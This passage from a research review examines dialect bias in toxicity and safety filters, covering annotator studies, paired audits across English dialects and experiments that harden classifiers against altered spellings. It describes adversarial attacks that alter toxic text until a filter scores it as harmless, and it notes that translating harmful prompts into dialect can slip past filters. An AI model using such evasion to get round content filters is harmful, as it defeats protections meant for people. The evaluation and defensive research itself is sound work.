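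Sap and colleagues, and later Zhou and colleagues, assume that neither group's tweets are more toxic on average. Another team argues that white-aligned tweets should, if anything, contain more hate speech, because African Americans are often its targets. This seems reasonable for racial hate, but it applies less to insults in general.

### How annotators' knowledge and beliefs affect labels

Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would judge tweets in AAE differently if they were told the likely dialect or the author's likely race. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and collected five ratings of each tweet in each of three conditions. The control group saw only the tweet, a second group also saw its likely dialect, and a third also saw its author's likely race, inferred from the dialect.

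| What annotators saw | AAE tweet could offend someone | AAE tweet offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The figures are the shares of "yes" answers; annotators could also answer "maybe". Both kinds of information made a statistically significant difference to answers about offence to anyone, but only race made a significant difference to answers about offence to the annotators themselves.

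This is the best evidence that some of the bias comes from annotators, because all three groups rated the same tweets, so differences in topic or swearing between dialects can't explain the change. But the instructions for the two informed groups also stated that certain words, including a reclaimed form of the n-word, are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the dialect from the effect of being told which words to excuse. Sap and colleagues add that about three quarters of the workers were white, and that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

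*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that telling annotators about dialect might also backfire by feeding their prejudices. Something similar seems to happen with language models, which developers increasingly use in place of human annotators. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the results. The classifiers had a higher FPR on AAE tweets than on SAE tweets. When the researchers included the dialect in the prompt, the share of AAE tweets assigned to negative categories went up. Sap and colleagues had found the opposite with human annotators.

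Replacing crowdworkers with language models is unlikely to remove the bias alone. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found that 18 of 19 models were more likely to label a message toxic in AAE than the same message in SAE. The messages were confrontational, however, so they were not clearly harmless.

Toxicity ratings also vary with annotators' own beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a later study led by Sap, measured those beliefs with scales from social psychology and compared them with the annotators' ratings of anti-Black content, AAE and vulgar language. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the result. Training a classifier on such annotators'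 labels would raise its false positives on AAE and reduce its recall on abuse aimed at Black people. The study also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language matched the ratings of annotators who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale better than those of other annotators.

Recruiting annotators carefully may not be enough to prevent dialect bias. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the five datasets in the 2019 comparison, but the classifier trained on it still labelled black-aligned tweets sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3% and 1.2%). For the Founta data, by contrast, 48% of the crowdworkers were in Venezuela, and according to the 2019 paper, they may not all have understood English well enough. When Sap and colleagues' control group rated tweets again, their ratings correlated with the original labels at 0.59 in the Davidson data but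 only 0.33 in the Founta data. Adversarial training on the Founta data would therefore teach a classifier to reproduce many labels that other annotators might not give.

### Is it the dialect or the swearing?

The main objection to these studies is that AAE and SAE tweets differ in more than dialect. They may cover different topics and contain different amounts of swearing, and a classifier that responds to swearing would flag one group more even if grammar had no effect on its output. Inferring dialect with Blodgett and colleagues' model makes this worse, because the model identifies a dialect rather than a speaker and may label as AAE the same tweets whose words annotators find offensive.

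The 2019 comparison addressed this by looking only at tweets that contained a particular word. Among tweets with the reclaimed form of the n-word, the classifier trained on the Founta data labelled 99.8% of black-aligned tweets and 99.7% of white-aligned ones as either hateful or abusive. The word alone was almost always enough to get a tweet flagged in either group, but it appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and only 0.15% of white-aligned ones, so it still contributed to the overall gap.

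The n-word contributed little to the overall gap, though. Across all tweets, this classifier labelled 28.9% of black-aligned tweets and 14.1% of white-aligned ones hateful or abusive, a difference of 14.8 points. The n-word and a common sexist insult, which the researchers tested in the same way, can account for at most 3.3 of those points. Sap and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by removing tweets that contained a given word and recalculating the correlation between AAE and toxic labels. Almost all of the correlations held up, except the one between AAE and the hateful label in the Founta data, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the reclaimed n-word.

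Swearing as a whole might explain most of the gap, though no single word does. Harris and colleagues trained classifiers built on the language model BERT and applied them to 50,000 tweets that were very likely AAE. They then replaced the swear words in roughly 6,000 of those tweets with milder words of similar meaning.

| Training data and category | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
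| Davidson, offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Founta, abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta, hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Despite the large drop, the classifier trained on the Davidson data still called 64.1% of the reworded tweets offensive, more than twice the rate for the full AAE sample (28.5%). Imperfect rewording may partly explain this high rate. In a manual check of 50 tweets, the program had removed all the swearing and kept the meaning in 78%. Other tweets, such as one about someone's "dry butt", kept their insulting tone.

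The size of the effect is also uncertain. In *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023) repeated the experiment without access to the original code or word list. They confirmed that tweets with the swearing removed are classified as toxic less often, but found the results very sensitive to the choice of replacement words.

To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues searched the same tweets for phrases typical of four kinds of AAE construction, including habitual "be" and double negatives. The rates for these tweets were close to those for the full sample. For example, 27.9% of the tweets with habitual "be" and similar markers came out as offensive, compared with 28.5% of the full sample. They conclude that these four kinds of grammar have little effect.

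This evidence is weaker than it sounds because all of the tweets were already very likely AAE, so the test compared them with each other rather than with SAE versions. A list of phrases also can't detect a missing word, so it misses most cases of copula omission, and the list included "gonna" and "wanna", which many SAE speakers use. Harris and colleagues call for a direct comparison with equivalent SAE sentences. Audits that put the same content into several dialects make that comparison.

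Topic seems to matter less than swearing. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted the words of 75,023 tweets from the Founta data into 30 topics and checked which ones were more common in AAE and in tweets labeled abusive or hateful. Most topics, such as war, sports or food, had little connection with either. One topic, named "cursing", was strongly linked to both, though many of its tweets were casual complaints or jokes with no clear intent to abuse. A separate topic of cursing and pornography was also linked to abusive labels, but it became less common as the probability of AAE rose. AAE was therefore associated with a particular vocabulary rather than with swearing in general. The researchers acknowledge that the dialect model may rely on the same cues as the annotators, which would exaggerate the link.

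Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested whether the number of expressions in a text from a dictionary of Black American speech predicted its toxicity score. They used tweets, YouTube film reviews and two sets of recorded interviews, and controlled for the kinds of words used and the parts of speech. The number of expressions usually predicted the score even with these controls. Texts by African American speakers also often scored higher than texts with a similar meaning by other speakers. The bias was stronger in the online text than in the interviews.

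One of their examples contains no swearing. Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a toxicity score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.24. The score from Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, rose from 0.03 to 0.76. The score from a version designed to reduce bias rose from 0.02 to 0.53, still high enough to be flagged at a threshold of 0.5. A single example is little evidence about averages, but it shows that spelling alone can change whether a sentence is flagged. This makes it more plausible that training a classifier against disguised spellings would affect people who write in dialect.

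Sap and colleagues repeated their test on tweets from people who had stated their own race. The classifier trained on the Davidson data gave these tweets an average probability of being "offensive" of 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. When tweets were sorted by inferred dialect, the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%. The gap is about two thirds smaller when tweets are sorted by stated race. Some of this reduction is expected because many African Americans don't tweet in AAE, and some may come from the dialect model's tendency to label tweets with swear words as AAE.

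The same objection applies to a recent audit, *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025), which tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition. Its average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE tweets and 0.148 for SAE tweets, and the paper reports that the AAE tweets were rated 1.8 times as toxic. The paper also includes an interactive tool with matched sentences, such as "She at the library studying" and its SAE equivalent. But the averages come from two separate sets of 10,000 tweets, selected only because Blodgett and colleagues' model gave each tweet a probability above 80% of being in one variety.

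Ghimire's audit didn't match the two sets of tweets for topic, length or swearing. One of the "AAE" tweets consists entirely of "Smh", an internet abbreviation for "shaking my head". The median score for AAE was about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must account for much of the average, and Ghimire doesn't report how many of those contained swear words. Ghimire also acknowledges assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The audit confirms that an older classifier still in use scores the two sets differently, but it can't show whether the difference comes from dialect or vocabulary.

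The older audits will soon be harder to rerun. Sap and colleagues collected their Perspective scores in December 2018, and once Jigsaw shuts the service down, nobody will be able to test whether later versions of the model had a smaller gap.

### Reclaimed words and in-group speech

According to the 2019 comparison, people generally regard the form of the n-word ending in "-er" as a racist slur, while African Americans typically use the form ending in "-a" innocuously. The researchers therefore expected classifiers to label the "-a" form as hate speech more often in white-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the Davidson data did so only slightly more often, for 64.5% of white-aligned tweets with the word and 57.8% of black-aligned ones. With the Founta data, the figures were 93.0% and 91.2%.

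These classifiers already flag nearly every tweet that contains the reclaimed "-a" form, so hardening one to treat respelled slurs like the originals would add few false positives on this word. It would add more if the classifier had learned to accept that form.

Similar problems affect LGBTQ speech. Resende and colleagues cite earlier research on drag queens in which machine learning models consistently rated features of in-group speech as more toxic. They note that such language may help members of the group cope with hostility.

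Exempting a community's vocabulary altogether would not solve the problem. Harris and colleagues point out that Black women, Black disabled people and Black LGBT people also face harassment from within the Black community, and that a classifier which flags harmless AAE too readily makes this abuse harder to find.

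## Audits that put the same content through filters in several dialects

In a paired audit, a researcher writes the same content in two varieties of English, runs both versions through a filter and compares the verdicts. Audits such as Ghimire's are open to the objection that AAE and SAE tweets differ in more than dialect. A paired audit keeps the content the same, so if a filter flags only the AAE version of a description of pizza on a plate, the topic can't be the cause.

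Only the pairs with different verdicts affect the result. Suppose that, out of N harmless texts, the filter flags b only in the dialect version and c only in the SAE version. The dialect gap is then

ΔFPR = (b − c)/N.

McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired verdicts, checks whether b and c, the numbers of texts whose verdict changed in each direction, differ by more than chance would explain. The gap depends only on b − c, so a filter could change its verdict on hundreds of texts and still have a gap of zero if b and c were equal.

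These audits depend on translations that change only the dialect, without adding swear words or turning neutral sentences into slang. If the originals are all in Standard American English (SAE), the audit also leaves out anything that people say only in another dialect.

### Image prompts in five dialects

Kim and colleagues used this design to test filters that screen prompts for image generators. They started with 4,616 prompts in SAE, of which 2,216 were harmful and 2,400 harmless. The harmful prompts came from an existing benchmark with 14 categories, such as bloody scenes, weapons and drug crimes. The language model GPT-5.4 wrote the harmless ones by expanding captions of everyday photographs into detailed prompts. It then translated every prompt into AAE, Chicano English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), Indian English and Jamaican English, which produced 23,080 dialect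 prompts.

The audit covered three text filters. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier, built on the language model DistilBERT, that outputs a probability of harm. LatentGuard compares a numerical representation of the prompt with representations of listed harmful concepts, and flags the prompt if any are similar enough. OpenAI's Moderation API is a commercial service that scores text for several categories of harm.

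| Variety | NSFW-T, FPR | NSFW-T, recall | LatentGuard, FPR | LatentGuard, recall | OpenAI, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singlish | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

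NSFW-T's false positive rate was twice as high on African American English as on Standard American English (SAE), and nearly three times as high on Chicano English. The filter flagged 676 more of the 2,400 harmless prompts in Chicano English than in SAE, so at least that many passed in SAE but were flagged in translation. The rate on Indian English was practically the same as on SAE, and the rate on Jamaican English was about half the SAE rate.

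LatentGuard's recall on harmful prompts was 15 points higher in AAE than in SAE, so Kim and colleagues say that it "over-flags" harmful AAE prompts. But the filter is meant to flag harmful prompts. Its higher false positive rate is what disadvantages AAE speakers, at 8.1% in AAE compared with 3.8% in SAE. Since both rates are higher in AAE, LatentGuard treats AAE roughly as it would treat SAE at a lower threshold.

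The OpenAI service had the opposite problem, catching about 10% fewer harmful prompts in AAE than in SAE and about 15% fewer in Jamaican English. It flagged at most six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in any variety. Its recall also fell when the researchers translated Standard German prompts into Bavarian (from 31.9% to 24.1%) and Modern Standard Arabic prompts into Egyptian Arabic (from 27.7% to 25.2%), while its false positive rate again barely changed.

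The service's recall is low even in SAE, probably because more than a third of the "harmful" prompts are about logos, cartoon characters, political figures or political metaphors. An image company may want to block these, but a general moderation service has little reason to flag them.

These results are hard to extend to the guard models that AI companies use in 2026, because the audit included none of them. NSFW-T is also a poor filter even in SAE, where it flagged 15.6% of ordinary scenes. The OpenAI service produced almost no false positives, which is encouraging, but the harmless prompts described food, animals, trains and landscapes. A filter that accepts such prompts in every dialect may still flag friendly swearing. Törnberg did find a difference between dialects for confrontational messages, so any remaining dialect gap in modern systems may appear mainly in text near the boundary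 between harmless and harmful.

### Comparing dialect with random typos

A filter might give unusual scores to any text unlike its training data, in which case dialect would be only one example of a general weakness. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random typos to the SAE prompts until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. To measure distance, they used CLIP, a model that turns text into a vector, meaning a list of numbers that represents its content. The procedure had five steps:

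1. Compute the cosine similarity between the vectors of an SAE prompt and its dialect version. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. This similarity is the target.
2. Add typos to the SAE prompt at a chosen rate, by replacing letters, deleting them or swapping neighbours.
3. Compute the similarity between the misspelled prompt and the original. If it is above the target, raise the rate of typos, and if it is below, lower it. Repeat until the similarity is within 0.005 of the target or the attempts run out, and keep the closest match.
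4. Run the misspelled prompt through the filter, and average the results over five random versions.
5. Subtract the change that the typos produced from the change that the dialect produced.

The table gives the changes from the SAE rate in percentage points. Each row uses typos that match the dialect in that row.

| Filter and measure | Dialect | Change with dialect | Change with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
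| NSFW-T, FPR | AAE | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| NSFW-T, FPR | Chicano English | +28.2 | −0.1 |
| LatentGuard, FPR | AAE | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| LatentGuard, FPR | Jamaican English | +2.7 | +5.2 |
| LatentGuard, recall | AAE | +15.1 | −3.6 |
| OpenAI, recall | AAE | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| OpenAI, recall | Jamaican English | −4.6 | −2.8 |

Typos had almost no effect on NSFW-T's false positives, so something more specific about the AAE and Chicano English prompts must have raised its scores. A harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in SAE, 0.92 in AAE and 0.04 with typos. Distance from SAE doesn't explain the higher scores either. The harmless Jamaican English prompts had a slightly lower CLIP similarity to SAE than the AAE ones (0.67 against 0.69), yet NSFW-T flagged them far less often.

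Results for the other filters are more mixed. Typos alone account for about 70% of LatentGuard's extra false positives on AAE and about 60% of the recall that the OpenAI service lost on Jamaican English, although Kim and colleagues call the effect of typos negligible. LatentGuard's higher recall on harmful AAE prompts does seem specific to dialect, since typos lowered its recall.

The match between typos and dialect is only approximate. The researchers equalised distances in CLIP's vectors, but NSFW-T and the OpenAI service represent text in their own ways, and the same typos might move a prompt more or less in those representations. Typos and dialect also change different words. In a prompt about a monster, typos turned "grotesque" into "grotgsque" and "fleshy" into "flesy", and NSFW-T's score dropped from 0.77 to 0.13. The AAE version kept both words and mostly changed the words around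 them. Some of the difference between typos and dialect may therefore come from which words changed.

### What the typo results suggest about hardening

No one hardened a filter in this audit, so its results can only suggest what training on random typos would do. NSFW-T's developers would have a reason to try it, because typos cut recall by as much as 6.6 points. But such training would probably do little to reduce the filter's false positives on AAE, because typos did not cause them.

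Training on misspelled prompts could help more with LatentGuard. If plenty of those prompts were harmless, LatentGuard might stop flagging harmless text for its spelling, and most of the increase for AAE might disappear. The same training might help the OpenAI service recover part of its lost recall on Jamaican English.

Training a filter on typos may affect its treatment of dialect more if the filter relies on CLIP's vectors. Kim and colleagues compared the directions in which dialect and typos moved each prompt's vector. A dialect shift and a typo shift were only 0.02 to 0.12 less similar than two typo shifts were to each other. The two kinds of change are distinguishable on average, but they overlap a great deal.

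NSFW-T's false positive rate changed by less than half a point with every set of typos, but by 28 points with Chicano English. A developer who tested harmless text only with random typos would have missed the larger change.

### How realistic the translations are

GPT-5.4's dialect prompts could be inaccurate or stereotyped, and no native speakers checked them. Kim and colleagues instead had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate each one back into SAE, then compared the result with the original SAE prompt. OpenAI's service gave both versions the same verdict in 98.9% of pairs, and a model trained to compare texts classified 98.5% of pairs as having the same content. An image generator with no filter also produced about equally toxic images from the dialect and SAE prompts.

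So the translations mostly kept the scenes that the prompts describe. But back-translation is a weak test for caricature, because a model can turn an exaggerated dialect sentence into good SAE and remove rude or casual words that the original translation added. For example, in one harmful prompt, GPT-5.4 changed an "exhausted" face to a "tired as hell" one. If Gemini turned that back into "exhausted", the comparison would not show the added swearing.

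Many of the changes are also more casual than dialectal. The skateboard prompt that scored 0.92 describes "a sick jump trick and stuff", and a Chicano English prompt about a train, whose score rose from 0.15 to 0.93, has lights "all glowing and stuff". Plenty of SAE speakers say "and stuff", but the SAE originals are strings of photographic terms that few people would say aloud. NSFW-T may have learned to associate casual English with sexual text. That would also fit its low scores for Jamaican English, where unfamiliar spellings such as "likkle gyal" replace the casual words. A third version of each prompt, in informal SAE, would help separate dialect from informality.

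If informality caused the false positives, the results would still matter, because people who write casually in AAE would still face them. But casual SAE writers would face them too, and the remedy would be different.

### Rule-based translation into 50 dialects

Software can produce dialect text by applying written grammar rules, without relying on a language model to imitate how people talk. In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) used Multi-VALUE, a program with 189 rules drawn from an atlas of English varieties. One rule turns "will join forces" into "finna join forces" for AAE. They applied the program to nine collections of true and false claims and news, producing about 195,000 texts in 50 dialects.

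They then tested 16 disinformation detectors, which predict whether a text is real or fake. This task differs from detecting toxicity, but the errors have the same form. A false positive here is a true item that the detector labels fake. As in the image-prompt audit, the main comparison measures dialect fairness in models that nobody had hardened against evasion.

Most differences were small. Of the ten detectors trained only on SAE, nine lost between 1.4 and 3.6 points of F1 on human-written text. BERT, for example, scored 98.1% in SAE and 96.4% in urban AAE. The tenth detector improved by 11.4 points, which the researchers attribute to its earlier training on tweets about COVID rather than news articles. In 33 of the 50 dialects, the detectors' main problem was failing to catch disinformation, and the average share of missed items was 1.4 points higher than in SAE.

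General-purpose language models without special training seemed to do much worse. Mistral-7B dropped from 89.3% to an average of 78.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 87.3% to 67.2%. These averages are hard to interpret, though. Mistral-7B scored 95.9% on Chicano English and 85.8% on urban AAE, but only 52.5% on colloquial American English, which is much closer to SAE than many of the varieties it handled well. Something other than dialect may explain these large differences. Both models are also small by 2026 standards.

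The rules can also damage a text. In the Newfoundland English set, the conversion removed "than" from a sentence about some restrictions being harder to enforce "than limits placed on travelers from other countries", so the comparison was lost. Lucas and colleagues checked each change against the atlas and found that, on average, only about 20% of the changes in human-written texts matched a documented feature. They also cite earlier work in which native speakers accepted more than 95% of Multi-VALUE's output, so the quality may depend heavily on the kind of text.

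The two translation methods produced very different versions of Chicano English. Multi-VALUE barely changed the original texts. In one example it only added "you know" to the end of a sentence, and the researchers discarded 29% of the Chicano English texts, largely because they were nearly identical to the originals. The detectors handled the remaining texts about as well as those in any other dialect. In GPT-5.4's translations, harmless prompts in Chicano English were further from SAE than those in any other dialect, and NSFW-T flagged them most often. The filters and tasks also differed, but the 28-point gap may depend a great deal on how GPT-5.4 renders Chicano English.

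### Training on dialect reversed the errors

Lucas and colleagues also trained detectors on dialect versions of the texts, which counts as hardening if one treats dialect as a way to change how a text is written while keeping its meaning. This training fixed one serious failure. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, scored only 87.3% on a mixture of human and machine-written text after training on SAE, but 97.1% after training on dialects.

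But false positives went up. With training on dialects alone, 43 of the 50 dialects had a higher false positive rate than SAE, by an average of 4.7 points. With SAE texts added, all 50 did, by an average of 11.3 points. The researchers attribute much of the 11.3-point average to dEFEND, an older detector with a gap of 43.5 points, so most of the other detectors must have had far smaller gaps. The texts kept their original labels when the researchers converted them into dialect, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the gaps.

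In an analysis of about 31,000 detector errors that the researchers attributed to dialect, 81% of the false positives had a confidence above 0.95, so raising the threshold slightly would not remove them. Tweets accounted for 72% of these false positives but made up a third of the test data, so the problem may be worse on social media than in news.

### Accuracy can hide a dialect gap

*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024), an earlier study, found little difference between dialects in toxicity judgements. It tested three small language models, Aya-23, Phi-3 Mini and a version of Mistral NeMo, on statements in 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. The models rated each statement from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely toxic). Software produced nearly all the dialect versions, including the ten nonstandard English varieties, which were generated with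 Multi-VALUE.

The researchers defined dialectal consistency as

1 − average of |accuracy on the standard variety − accuracy on the dialect|.

It averaged 96%, while agreement with human ratings averaged 49%. They concluded that the models' low agreement with people was the more urgent problem.

A filter can score high on this measure and still have a large dialect gap, because extra false positives and extra correct flags cancel out. In Kim and colleagues' data, NSFW-T's FPR was 16.8 points higher on AAE than on SAE, but its recall was also 16.5 points higher. With 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts, its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% on SAE to 77.5% on AAE. Its dialectal consistency for AAE would therefore be above 99%, even though it flagged twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in SAE. The models that Faisal and colleagues tested are also several generations old, so their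 study is mainly of historical interest.

### Text by native speakers

Dialect text from people who speak the dialect avoids caricature, but it is scarce. Lucas and colleagues knew of no dataset of disinformation that people originally wrote in a nonstandard dialect of English. Faisal and colleagues had one Bengali speaker from Dhaka restate translated sentences in casual speech, which a speech recogniser transcribed.

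The closest thing to a native-text audit of current guard models concerns Singlish. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, collected comments from Singaporean web forums, turned some of them into chatbot requests, and added texts that a language model had written to fool existing filters. Human reviewers removed generated texts that were nonsensical or unlike local usage. The final set has 1,341 Singlish texts, including 293 written to fool filters.

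On Singlish, gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 81.7%, Qwen3Guard 79.0%, WildGuard 78.9%, Llama Guard 4 60.5% and Perspective 37.8%. Newer systems did better, but F1 is a poor guide to false positives here because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, so a filter that flagged every text would score about 87%. The benchmark has no SAE versions of the texts, so nobody can use it to calculate a dialect gap. Three language models labeled the texts by majority vote, after their labels agreed reasonably well with those of six Singlish-speaking experts on 50 examples.

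Chua and colleagues contrast WildGuard's score of 86.1% on standard English benchmarks with its 47.3% on their own benchmark. But the lower figure averages Singlish with Chinese, Malay and Tamil translations, and WildGuard scored only 2.3% in Tamil. On Singlish alone, it scored about seven points lower than on English, and the Singlish set includes deliberately difficult texts.

The best evidence about false positives is a single phrase, "jump down MRT track", which Singaporeans use to express frustration. The MRT is the city's train system, and most of the filters flagged the phrase as self-harm. An audit that began with SAE sentences would probably never include it. A filter should perhaps flag the literal SAE translation, so a fair comparison would use an SAE idiom that expresses the same frustration. Finding that idiom requires a person who knows both varieties well.

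Research on emotion detection suggests that text with more features of African American English (AAE) can cause errors even without translation. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared texts with few and many such features and found that the false positive rate of the SpanEmo model rose from 25% to 60%. The best models also falsely detected anger and disgust more often in AAE. But the two groups contained different texts, so topic may explain part of the rise, and emotion models are not safety filters.

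*AfriGuard* (2026) provides safe and unsafe prompts in English and ten African languages, based on local scenarios, and uses them to compare guard models. This is closer to what an audit of AAE would need, although it compares languages rather than dialects. A similar set of prompts for AAE could start with AAE speakers' own harmless and harmful messages and have the same people write natural SAE versions.

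### Harm that filters miss

The dialect gap measures only false positives, so unlike equalised odds, it doesn't reflect the OpenAI service's lower recall in AAE and Jamaican English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that recent audits treat differences in chatbot behaviour by dialect as a quality-of-service harm, and the same idea applies to filters. If a moderation service misses more abuse in Jamaican English, people who receive abuse in that dialect get less protection.

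The effect of missing harmful content depends on where the filter is used. When an image filter misses a harmful prompt, the user usually gets what they asked for, and any harm falls mostly on others. On a forum, the people most likely to read abuse in a dialect are often those who speak it. *LionGuard* (2024), which presents a moderation classifier for Singapore, includes a comment that insults people as "CECA dogs", a local slur for Indian migrants. None of OpenAI's service, Perspective and Llama Guard flagged it as hateful. The local classifier caught it, but missed a comment calling Malaysian residents "leeches", which OpenAI's service and Llama Guard did flag. These hand-picked examples show that a general filter can miss abuse expressed in local vocabulary, but they don't establish how often each filter misses abuse.

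Missed harm also gives developers a reason to harden filters against dialect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people could translate harmful prompts into a dialect to evade a filter. Training the filter only on harmful prompts in that dialect would shrink the recall gap but probably widen the gap in false positives. Adding harmless dialect text should reduce this risk, but the detectors that Lucas and colleagues trained on both true and false items in dialect still had more false positives on dialect than on SAE. Developers who want equal protection therefore need to measure recall and FPR in each dialect before and after they harden a filter.

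## Experiments that harden classifiers against altered words and spellings

No published study appears to have measured a toxicity classifier's false positive rate (FPR) on harmless dialect text before and after hardening it against altered words or spellings. Xia and colleagues come close, since they lowered the FPR on AAE text, but they used adversarial debiasing, which isn't a form of hardening. Researchers who do harden classifiers usually report how often attacks still work and how accurate the classifier remains on ordinary text. A few also compare results across groups, but mostly groups that the text mentions, such as women or Muslims, rather than writers of different dialects.

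Several of these experiments still include enough numbers to calculate how hardening changed false positives on harmless text in general. False positives rose in some cases and fell in others.

### Training on altered toxic text

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, wrote a program called ToxicTrap that makes small changes to a toxic text until a classifier scores it as harmless. They attacked classifiers built on BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, then added the altered texts to the training data with their original labels and retrained the classifiers.

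On the Davidson tweets, this adversarial training cut ToxicTrap's success rate from 72% to 11%. Training on five other attacks cut it to 6%, but F1 averaged over the three tweet categories fell from 0.730 to 0.685. On comments from a Jigsaw dataset, training on ToxicTrap's own output reduced its success rate only from 99% to 60%.

The paper gives no FPRs and no results by group, but its averages for the Jigsaw comments allow an estimate of the FPR and of recall on toxic comments. Recall averaged over the toxic and harmless categories rose from 0.794 to 0.811, average F1 stayed at 0.823, and about 5% of the test comments were toxic. These figures are consistent with an FPR that rose from about 1.1% to 1.4% and a recall on toxic comments that rose from about 60% to 64%. The classifier did not get better at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones, so on ordinary text the hardening had much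 the same effect as slightly lowering the threshold.

The increase could be larger for AAE. ToxicTrap altered only texts with toxic labels, which can teach a classifier to treat unusual spellings as a sign of toxicity. In the Davidson data, almost all of the AAE tweets that Halevy and colleagues counted also carry a toxic label.

Some of the altered tweets were also no longer offensive. One tweet used a swear word to complain about a band's arena tour. ToxicTrap replaced the swear word with "lousy", and the classifier then scored the tweet as harmless, which seems right. Adversarial training treats that score as an error and would teach the classifier to flag the milder complaint too.

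### Comparing three ways to harden a classifier

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, hardened BERT and RoBERTa in three ways. They trained each model on Jigsaw comments, which people wrote, and separately on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. They then attacked the models by changing words, and tried these defences:

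- Augmentation adds altered texts to the training data, in this case one for every three ordinary texts.
- Gradient-based adversarial training changes the numbers that represent the words, rather than the words themselves. It moves them in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, then trains on the result.
- Switching off attention heads needs no training. An attention head is a component that passes information between words. Each model has 144 of them, and the researchers disabled the two that contributed most to the attack's success.

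The table gives the results for RoBERTa.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy on ordinary text | Accuracy on altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, no hardening | 94.45% | 0.00% |
| Jigsaw, augmentation | 83.56% | 59.09% |
| Jigsaw, gradient-based training | 94.89% | 69.01% |
| Jigsaw, two heads off | 93.89% | 73.14% |
| ToxiGen, no hardening | 86.24% | 0.00% |
| ToxiGen, augmentation | 86.48% | 58.89% |
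| ToxiGen, gradient-based training | 86.90% | 38.67% |
| ToxiGen, two heads off | 85.52% | 29.78% |

The altered texts are the ones that fooled the original classifier, which is why its accuracy on them is zero.

On Jigsaw, augmentation lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary text by almost 11 points. The paper doesn't split the errors into false positives and missed toxicity, but only 7.9% of the test comments were toxic, so the model can't have missed toxicity in more than that share of them.

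Of the comments, 92.1% were harmless and 7.9% were toxic. Before augmentation, RoBERTa misclassified 5.55% of them, so its false positive rate (FPR) was at most 5.55/92.1, or 6.0%. After augmentation, it misclassified 16.44%. Missed toxic comments could account for at most 7.9 points of that, so at least 8.6 points were harmless comments that it flagged, and the FPR was at least 8.6/92.1, or 9.3%. If it still caught half of the toxic comments, the FPR was 13.6%.

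So augmentation increased RoBERTa's false positives by at least half. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.88% to 88.74%, but the same calculation doesn't show whether its false positives increased, because its false positive rate was at most 5.6% before augmentation and at least 3.7% after.

Augmentation did no such harm on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga think this is because the Jigsaw classifiers depend heavily on a single attention head, which the new training data disrupts, while the ToxiGen classifiers rely on many heads. The explanation fits their measurements, but they did not test it separately. The difference between the two datasets means that a developer can't assume augmentation will be harmless on one dataset because it was harmless on another.

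The Jigsaw result for gradient-based training was fragile. RoBERTa's accuracy on altered text fell from 69% after one pass through the training data to 12% after the next, and the table gives the best pass. The method otherwise looks like the best choice on Jigsaw, since accuracy on ordinary text rose slightly.

### Most of the altered comments were harmless

The attack made toxic comments look harmless and harmless comments look toxic. RoBERTa's Jigsaw test set contained only 583 toxic comments, and the attack succeeded on 2,415 comments, so at least 76% of the altered comments were harmless. A classifier that never flagged anything would have scored about 76% on them, better than any of the three defences.

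The accuracy figures for altered Jigsaw comments therefore combine success at catching disguised abuse, which is the usual purpose of hardening, with success at leaving harmless comments alone when their wording changes, which dialect speakers need.

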